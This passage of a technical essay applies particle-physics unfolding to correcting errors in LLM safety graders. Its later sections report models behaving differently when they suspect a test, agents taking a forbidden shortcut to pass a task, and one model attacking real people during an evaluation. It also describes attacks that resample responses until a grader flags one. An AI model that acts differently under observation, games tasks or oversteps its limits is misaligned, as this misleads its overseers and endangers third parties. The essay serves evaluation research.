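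They repeated the test on a steeply falling spectrum of particle jets, and the intervals failed badly in the first four of ten bins. The intervals there were very narrow, so a small bias was enough to push them off the true value. With 60 narrow bins instead of 10 wide ones, the errors in K were about 100 times smaller, and adding up the narrow bins at the end restored coverage. Zech also tried unfolding into narrow bins and merging them in pairs to reduce fluctuations, but describes the attempt as a failure. The two results are compatible, because Stanley and colleagues removed the bias but got longer intervals. Zech concludes that, until a better method exists, physicists have to adjust the simulated spectrum until it agrees with the data.

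Narrow bins do not correct for variables that the histogram leaves out. In Volobouev's example, how precisely a detector measures a jet's momentum also depends on the jet's direction. A matrix for momentum alone therefore averages over an assumed distribution of directions. Volobouev calls this "insufficient causation" because the true momentum alone does not determine the probabilities of the recorded values.

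Volobouev warns that several analyses at the Large Hadron Collider derive K from the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and then present the unfolded results as a way to constrain theories beyond it. A new theory may predict a different mix of events within each bin. If that theory is right, K is wrong, and the unfolded result may be biased toward the Standard Model.

A grader's matrix changes when the mix of responses within a class changes, but not when only the failure rate rises. Similarly, *Treatment of flux shape uncertainties in unfolded, flux-averaged neutrino cross-section measurements* (2020) notes that doubling the strength of a neutrino beam at every energy leaves the matrix K unchanged. When the matrix does change, so does the unfolded result.

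A pass/fail matrix has only two true bins, so both are very wide. "Acceptable" covers curt refusals as well as long, harmless discussions of a dangerous topic. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 21% of harmless discussions. If discussions make up 20% of the acceptable responses in the calibration set, the specificity there is 0.95. With the same error rates, it is 0.93 on a more verbose model, for which discussions make up 30%, and 0.97 on a terser one, for which they make up 10%.

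### The effect on a corrected rate

Suppose the evaluator calibrates this grader at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the tested model truly fails 2% of the time. If the specificity on that model's responses is 0.93, the grader flags 8.7% of them and the corrected rate is 4.3%. If it is 0.97, the grader flags 4.7% and the corrected rate is −0.3%, so the model appears to have no failures.

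A large calibration set makes these errors harder to notice. With 2,000 graded responses, 4,000 labeled acceptable responses and 100 labeled failures, the talkative model's interval is 4.3% ± 1.7 points, which excludes the true rate. The upper end of the terse model's interval is about 1.0%, half the true rate. The terse model's estimate is negative, but it is less than half a standard error below zero, so it would not alert a reader to the problem.

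Fiedler derives the bias that results from using one model's error rates to correct another's grades. For failures, it is

bias = [θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp] / J,

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the grader's values on the tested model minus those from the calibration set, and J comes from the calibration set. The formula contains no sample size. As with sampling errors in K, specificity matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, a two-point drop in specificity adds 2.3 points to the corrected rate, while a 24-point drop in sensitivity takes off only 0.6.

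### The same grader on two models

Fiedler tested how much graders' error rates differ between the models they grade. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Other models then graded the reasoning without seeing the final answer. The answer key determined which answers were correct, so human labeling errors did not affect the results. Because a failure here is a wrong answer, the experiment tests grading in general, not safety grading.

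On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large failed 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.38 for Qwen (0.28 to 0.49). A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also failed 25% of Gemma's correct answers, which suggests that something about Gemma's responses caused the errors, rather than a quirk of one grader.

Fiedler then estimated the difference in accuracy between the two models in several ways, using labels for a random third of the questions (239 in biology). The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in parentheses.

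| Method | Labels used | Biology (truth +4.8) | Math (truth +0.3) | Engineering (truth +1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | Full set for Qwen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | Full set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |
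| PPI++ | Half set for each model | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |
| PPI++ | Full set for each model | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | +4.7 (−1.0 to 10.2) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw grades were also wrong, but by less. Most of the error came from Gemma's corrected accuracy, which was 24% when its true accuracy was 77%. The bias formula, with Fiedler's measured error rates, accounts for about 46 of those 52 points.

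A raw comparison can also be right by accident. When grading law questions, Mistral Large overstated each model's accuracy by 39 points. The errors canceled, so the raw difference of 2.5 points nearly matched the true difference of 2.6. An evaluator who looked only at the difference would have concluded that the grader was reliable.

### Changes in style, topic and attack

Fiedler's two models differed in many ways. *Know Thy Judge* isolates one of them, writing style. A language model rewrote each of the paper's 100 labeled responses as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A human annotator then labeled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels and matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

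Three of the four graders missed more harmful responses when the responses read like stories. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer but wrongly flagged 18% of safe responses, up from 12%. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

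With HarmBench's classifier, stories also lowered the share of safe responses wrongly flagged, from 22% to 14%. Both changes make a model look safer. Suppose an evaluator calibrated this classifier on the original responses, then tested a model that writes in a storytelling style and gives unsafe responses 20% of the time. The classifier would flag 24% of its responses, and the correction would lower that to 3%, much further from the true rate.

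*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares graders across tested models, attacks and topics. People labeled only responses that one grader had already flagged, so the paper's accuracy figures do not apply to all responses. The comparison uses 2,746 of the labeled responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. When users asked for harmful content without any trick, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. On a balanced set J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so these figures correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16.

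Each pairing averaged about 137 responses, so chance alone would typically move such a difference by about 6 points. The 13-point gap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the topic and the request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the graders handled best raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting value as 53%). A grader's error rates could therefore be quite different in an evaluation whose requests cover different topics from the calibration set.

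The strongest current models may be more consistent graders, but none of these three studies used one. The studies still show that an evaluator cannot assume a grader is consistent without testing it.

### Choosing responses by their score

Selecting responses by score can change a grader's error rates even when the model, the topic and the style stay the same. Some attacks generate many responses to a request and keep the one that a grader scores as most harmful. A score reflects both real harm and grader error, so the highest-scoring response is usually one whose harm the grader greatly overestimated. If most of the responses are refusals, they differ little in real harm, and the grader's error largely determines which one is kept.

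Suppose a model gives only acceptable responses to a request, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of them. An attacker samples several responses and submits one that the grader flags, if there is one. If the errors are independent, the attacker has a 40% chance of finding a flagged response among 10 samples and a 99.4% chance among 100. The grader's specificity is 0.95 on random responses but almost zero on those the attacker selects from 100 samples, so a matrix measured on random responses cannot correct the result. In practice, errors on similar responses are likely to be correlated, so the attacker's chance of success would rise more slowly with the number of samples.

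Attacks that use a grader's scores as feedback can have the same effect, because they can improve the score without producing more harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed.

Scoring the selected responses with a different grader helps only if the second grader makes different mistakes. The researchers tested this by measuring a grader's accuracy on responses that all the other graders got wrong. One grader's accuracy was 59% overall but 30% on these responses. Calibrating on responses that the attack has selected in the same way is safer, but it requires new labels for each attack. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of counting the first flag as a success.

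### Calibrating each model separately

An evaluator can avoid borrowing error rates by labeling some of the tested model's own responses. In Fiedler's biology test, calibrating the grader separately for each model took 478 labels instead of 239. The Rogan–Gladen estimator no longer gave a narrow interval around a wrong answer, but its interval for Gemma was 116 points wide because J was near zero.

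PPI++ did better with the original 239 labels, split between the two models. It gave the right sign in biology, and its intervals contained the true difference in math and engineering. The biology estimates were still about 10 points too high, and both intervals in the table did not contain the true values. All the results come from one random split of the questions, and PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when a grader is this weak, so an unlucky split is a likely explanation.

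Separate calibration takes a lot of labeling in safety tests, because every new version of a model needs its own labels. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, PPI++ gained little over using the labels alone. Much of the labeling saved by a grader comes from reusing its calibration, and these results cast doubt on that practice.

Evaluators can still use the grader to choose which responses people read, as in the earlier example of labeling all the flagged responses and a random sample of the others. This requires no assumption about how the grader behaves on other models.

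### Checking whether the error rates have changed

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval far from zero is strong evidence against sharing a calibration, as in biology, where the difference was −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13). An interval that contains zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In math the interval contained zero, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma clearly behind when it was nearly tied.

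The interval may be too wide to exclude a harmful difference. J also adds sensitivity and specificity together, so opposite changes in the two can cancel. In engineering, Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference, but it also wrongly failed fewer of Gemma's correct answers. The interval for the difference in J contained zero, yet the shared calibration turned a true gap of 1.2 points into 20.8.

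The problem is worse for rare failures. If the sensitivity in the main example rises from 0.90 to 0.92 while the specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93, J stays at 0.85, but the corrected rate is 4.4% instead of 2%. Fiedler also advises reporting sensitivity and specificity themselves. The difference in specificity is the more useful check for a safety test.

This check needs too many labels to be practical at low failure rates. Detecting a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 with 80% probability takes about 2,200 labeled acceptable responses from each model. If people labeled that many random responses from the tested model, they would already know its failure rate to within about 0.6 points. With 100 labels per model, the interval for the difference in specificity would be about ±6.6 points, so a harmful change would probably go unnoticed. A small check can catch a failure like the one in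 biology, where the false-flag rates differed by 24 points, but it cannot show that a calibration is accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 2%.

### Varying the error rates

Physicists often unfold with more than one simulation and add the difference between the results to the error bars. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (2026), from the BaBar experiment, gets its second matrix by reweighting. The physicists divide simulated events into six regions according to how well they fit the expected pattern, build a matrix for each region, then reweight the six matrices and add them up.

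An evaluator can reweight a calibration set in the same way without collecting new labels. Suppose a program can recognize harmless discussions, and they make up 30% of the tested model's responses, compared with 20% in the calibration set. Giving them more weight lowers the estimated specificity from 0.95 to 0.93, and the corrected rate returns to 2%. Reweighting corrects only for differences the evaluator measures, and it makes the estimate noisier. With 400 labeled acceptable responses, 80 of them discussions, the standard error of the false-flag rate rises from 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points because the estimate relies more on those 80.

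*Angular differential and elemental fragmentation cross sections* (2025), a study of fragments from nuclear collisions, reports a related check. The physicists altered the shape of the simulated spectrum, unfolded it with the original matrix and recovered the altered shape within statistical errors. This is reassuring about the spectrum they were measuring, but such a test provides little evidence about variables that stay the same in the simulation.

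If the evaluator does not know what has changed, it is more honest to use a range of error rates than a single value. Suppose the grader flags 6.7% of responses and its sensitivity is 0.90. If its specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, the true failure rate is between 0 and 4.3%, before allowing for sampling error. This method needs no labels from the tested model, but the evaluator has to justify the range. Calibrating on several earlier models would help, although with 400 labeled acceptable responses per model, each specificity estimate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. Specificity may also vary much more than in this example, as Fiedler's false-flag rates of 1% and 25% suggest.

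The evaluator can also report how large a change in the grader's error rates would overturn the conclusion. With a flagged rate of 6.7%, the model would meet a 1% limit if the grader's specificity were 0.941 instead of 0.95. When a conclusion depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in specificity, the evaluator needs labeled outputs from the tested model to support it.

The method of Shen and colleagues, described earlier, builds such ranges into the estimate. They prove that fixing the rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more data does not remove. Labels from the tested model reduce this bias but do not eliminate it. With 500 such labels and 2,000 further grades, a two-point error in the assumed specificity shifts the main example's estimate by about 1 point, compared with 2.3 points without the labels. With enough data, the unrestricted method therefore does better,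 because its noise keeps shrinking while the bias from the wrong rates remains.

The method still needs human labels on the tested model to set the ranges, but it makes better use of them. Shen and colleagues leave transferring error rates from one well-labeled task to another for future work, and Chen and colleagues list error rates that vary with the response as an open problem.

### Designs that separate bias from behavior

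We cannot tell from grades alone whether a grader's error rates have changed. A flagged rate of 6.7% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time and a grader with a specificity of 0.95, or equally well from a model that never fails and a grader with a specificity of 0.933. Collecting more grades would not distinguish these cases, so statisticians say that the failure rate is not identified.

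Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study the same difficulty in graders that compare two answers. A common way to remove a preference for elaborate answers is to fit

P(grader prefers a to b) = σ(s_a − s_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each answer has a quality s, and x is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient c measures the bias toward elaborate answers, and κ is a preference for whichever answer comes first.

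If c falls by some amount and the quality of every elaborate answer rises by the same amount, the predicted probabilities don't change. The comparisons therefore contain no information about how much of an elaborate answer's success is due to quality. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in 48 sets of answers graded by real models. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added nothing. The software still returns a value for c, but it comes from the Bayesian prior, which in effect assumes that elaboration and quality are unrelated.

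The assumption is sometimes badly wrong. In a set of news summaries that people had scored, longer summaries tended to be better. With a correction for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52% without it.

Showing the grader the same content in a terse and an elaborate version solves the problem. Both versions have the same quality by design, so any consistent preference between them must come from the grader. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the comparisons determined c clearly without relying on a prior. This design needs no human labels, but it took up to 6,320 graded comparisons per set and measures only the grader's bias about the feature that differs between the versions.

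Where such pairs are not available, Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6% of sets. The rule also missed many helpful corrections, applying them in 34% of cases with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

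The rewriting experiment in *Know Thy Judge* is a paired design for safety graders. An evaluator could have a language model rewrite the calibration responses in the tested model's style, grade them again and compute a new K from the old labels. People would need to relabel only enough of them to confirm that rewriting had not changed their harmfulness. If 100 relabeled responses all kept their original label, the share of all rewritten responses whose correct label had changed could still be as high as 3%. The new K would account for style, but not for a different mix of topics or a kind of response missing from the calibration set.

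## What correcting the grades cannot recover

Even if an evaluator knows the tested model's response matrix K exactly, the corrected result can still give no information, or misleading information, about the behavior that matters most, and grading more responses will not fix this.

### Severity levels that receive the same grades

Take an invented grader that cannot tell partial compliance from severe failure:

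| Grade given | True refusal | True partial compliance | True severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Partial | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Severe | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One model refuses 90% of the time, partially complies 8% of the time and fails severely 2% of the time. Another also refuses 90% of the time, but it partially complies 2% of the time and fails severely 8% of the time. The second model fails severely four times as often, yet the expected grades for both are 83.0% refusal, 12.2% partial compliance and 4.8% severe failure.

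The null space of K is the set of changes in the truth that K maps to zero. Here it contains the change (0, 1, −1), which turns severe failures into partial compliance, and all multiples of it. If p solves q = Kp, adding any of these changes to p gives another solution, and no amount of data on q can distinguish the two. A matrix that is only ill-conditioned shrinks some changes without removing them, so enough data could in principle recover them.

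K has no inverse in this example, but the smoothing methods still return an answer. D'Agostini's update multiplies the partial and severe shares by the same factor, because their columns in K are identical. The ratio between the two shares therefore never moves from its starting value. The curvature penalty prefers a partial share near one third, so it assigns everything it can to that level. The table shows the results for the second model with noise-free grades:

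| Method | Partial | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2% | 8% |
| D'Agostini, from equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| D'Agostini, from a previous model with 10% partial and 1% severe | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Curvature penalty, very small τ | 10% | 0% |

All of these answers fit the grades, and further iterations would not change them. Neither a goodness-of-fit test nor a stability check would reveal that the split between the two levels came entirely from the method.

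Two columns that are identical in the true K usually look slightly different in an estimated K because of chance. Software can then invert the estimate, which hides the problem, as it does with a nearly worthless pass/fail grader. Before inverting K, an evaluator should check whether the calibration counts for neighboring levels differ by more than chance would explain.

Volobouev looked for this effect in the two simulated spectra used to test the information criterion. The matrices had 420 and 1,000 true bins but only 100 and 200 recorded ones, and a matrix with more true bins than recorded bins always has a null space. Volobouev added to this null space the patterns that K shrinks too much for computer arithmetic to recover. In both examples, part of the unfolding bias lay in the enlarged null space. Volobouev calls that part "in some sense, irreducible," because recovering it would take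 assumptions beyond those needed for smoothing. In 2023, Volobouev described the null space as "virtually never analyzed" in particle physics.

Volobouev regards this bias as a possible argument against unfolding, since folding a prediction and comparing the result with the recorded data avoids the bias. But folding does not restore the missing information. An evaluator who folds the claims "8% partial, 2% severe" and "2% partial, 8% severe" gets the same expected grades for both, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

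The two levels add up to 10% in every solution, so their sum is the number to report. The grades determine a weighted sum of shares only if applying the same weights to every change in the null space gives zero. The sum of the two levels meets this condition, because 1 − 1 = 0, but the severe share alone does not. Merging the levels causes no wide-bin bias here, because the grader treats both levels the same way regardless of their proportions. For the severe share alone, the grades show only that it is between 0 and 10%. If a release decision depends on where the share falls in that range, the evaluator needs a grader that separates the two levels, or people to read a sample of the responses.

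Merging levels does not always work. Suppose a pass/fail grader flags 5% of refusals, 50% of partial responses and 95% of severe failures. It flags 13.1% of responses from a model whose true shares are 90%, 2% and 8%, and also from a model whose true shares are 84%, 14% and 2%. Whichever two levels are merged, their combined share differs between the models, so it cannot be recovered from the flagged rate. The flagged rate determines only a score that counts each partial response as half a severe failure, which is 9% for both models.

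### Events that never reach the detector

Some particles leave no record. Kuusela accounts for this in K by multiplying the probability that the detector records an event by the probability that a recorded event lands in bin i. Each column of K then sums to the detector's efficiency for that true bin instead of to 1. If the efficiency is 70%, the correction divides by 0.7.

Responses that a grader leaves ungraded need the same treatment. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are failures, and the grader makes no mistakes but declines to grade 30% of the failures and 2% of the acceptable responses. It grades 35 failures and 931 acceptable responses, so the failure rate among graded responses is 3.6%. Dividing 35 by 0.70 and 931 by 0.98 restores the true counts and the failure rate of 5%. Unlike physicists, who cannot count the particles they missed, evaluators know that 34 responses went ungraded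 and can treat "ungraded" as one more grade.

No correction can recover a type of event whose detection efficiency is zero. Its column of K contains only zeros, so any number of these events could exist without changing the data. For example, some particles travel close to the beam, where there is no detector. Physicists therefore often publish a result for a "fiducial" region, a range of energies and directions that the detector covers well. To estimate a total for all directions, they divide the corrected count by the share of events that theory places inside the region. If the corrected count is 400, a share of 0.5 gives a total of 800 and a share of 0.4 gives 1,000, and the events inside the region cannot show which total is right.

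In a safety evaluation, the prompts that nobody ran lie outside the region. A corrected rate of 2% describes the tested kinds of prompts in the tested settings, including the language, the length of the conversation and the tools available to the model. The rate in use is

c·θ_tested + (1 − c)·θ_untested,

where c is the share of use that resembles the test. If c is 0.9 and the tested rate is 2%, the rate in use could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. A narrower range requires an assumption about the untested prompts, which plays the part of the physicists' theory but usually has much less behind it. Evaluators often don't know c either.

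Williams and colleagues list limited coverage and unrepresentative prompts among the reasons that conventional evaluations may predict behavior in deployment poorly. Starting from real conversations, as they do, widens coverage considerably but still leaves out whatever people will ask of a new model that they did not ask of the old one. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot use this approach because user conversations are private. These evaluators can do what physicists do and report the region they measured along with the result, such as a failure rate of "2% of single-turn English prompts drawn from this list, without tools". Reporting only that "the model fails 2% of the time" would extrapolate beyond what they measured.

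### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a particle, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and adjust its behavior. If it does, even a perfect correction of the grades recovers only how the model behaves under test, which may differ from how it behaves in use. Unfolding cannot remove this difference, because the difference does not come from errors in the grades.

Evaluators have good evidence that models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion often enough to make the tests unreliable. Telling a model that it is in real use does not remove the suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being tested.

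Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave models instructions to help cover up crimes, then repeated the test with an added request to say whether the situation was an evaluation. In 7 of 10 runs, GPT-5.2 said that it was. But the transcripts showed models treating the added request as a sign of a test. Their answers therefore could not establish that the models had suspected a test in the original experiment, or that suspicion explained their good behavior there.

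A model could suspect a test every time and still act as it would otherwise, so suspicion alone does not show that a score is wrong. But frequent suspicion leaves room for a large error. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of its responses and has a true failure rate of 2% over the whole test. If it never fails when suspicious, all the failures come from the other 5% of responses, where the failure rate is 40%. If suspicion makes no difference, the failure rate in those responses is 2%, and the overall rate is the same as in the first case.

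Even with enough responses of both kinds, comparing those in which the model suspects a test with the others would not establish whether suspicion changes the failure rate. A model is probably more likely to suspect a test when the prompt is blatant, and blatant prompts may change the failure rate for other reasons.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of test awareness on a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, drawing on the company's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a grader then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for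 Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

The 43% is a flagged rate, subject to the same errors as any other grade. It also doesn't show whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. cheema notes that Anthropic acknowledges test awareness lowers its confidence in the model's safety, but finds almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. An earlier Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

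### Whether suspicion changes behavior

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' ability to recognize tests, points out that a model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, or worse because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured the change directly at OpenAI. They compared agents' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production, on long tasks where the agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were in use, whereas people usually fear that tests make models look safer than they are.

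Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the evaluation. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective moved success rates substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong one moved them in the other. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test had the largest gaps between evaluation and production. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behavior, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap, because the production decisions were comparable but not identical, and a grader might make different errors on them.

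A smaller experiment found that one model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the change people fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut, and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this one task because it had seemed the most telling. The result need not conflict with that of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line announced a test and also told the model that its behavior was being measured.

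Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing an internal pattern associated with being tested led to moderately more misaligned behavior, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did, and work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. With results this mixed, no single correction factor could convert a behavior's rate under test into its rate in use.

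Evaluators also should not discount a failure just because the model thought the situation was fake. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

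An evaluator can measure the effect of a cue by adding it to a random half of the test runs. If the grader's error rates are the same in both halves, its false flags cancel, and the difference in failure rates is the difference in flagged rates divided by J. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, detecting a change in the failure rate from 2% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 3,800 responses in each half. The evaluator should hide any remarks about being tested from the grader, since they could change how it grades.

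Such an experiment measures the effect of adding a cue, not how the model would behave without suspicion. If the model already suspects a test in nearly every run, an extra cue may change little even though suspicion strongly affects its behavior. Comparing the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this problem but requires production data that most outside evaluators cannot obtain.
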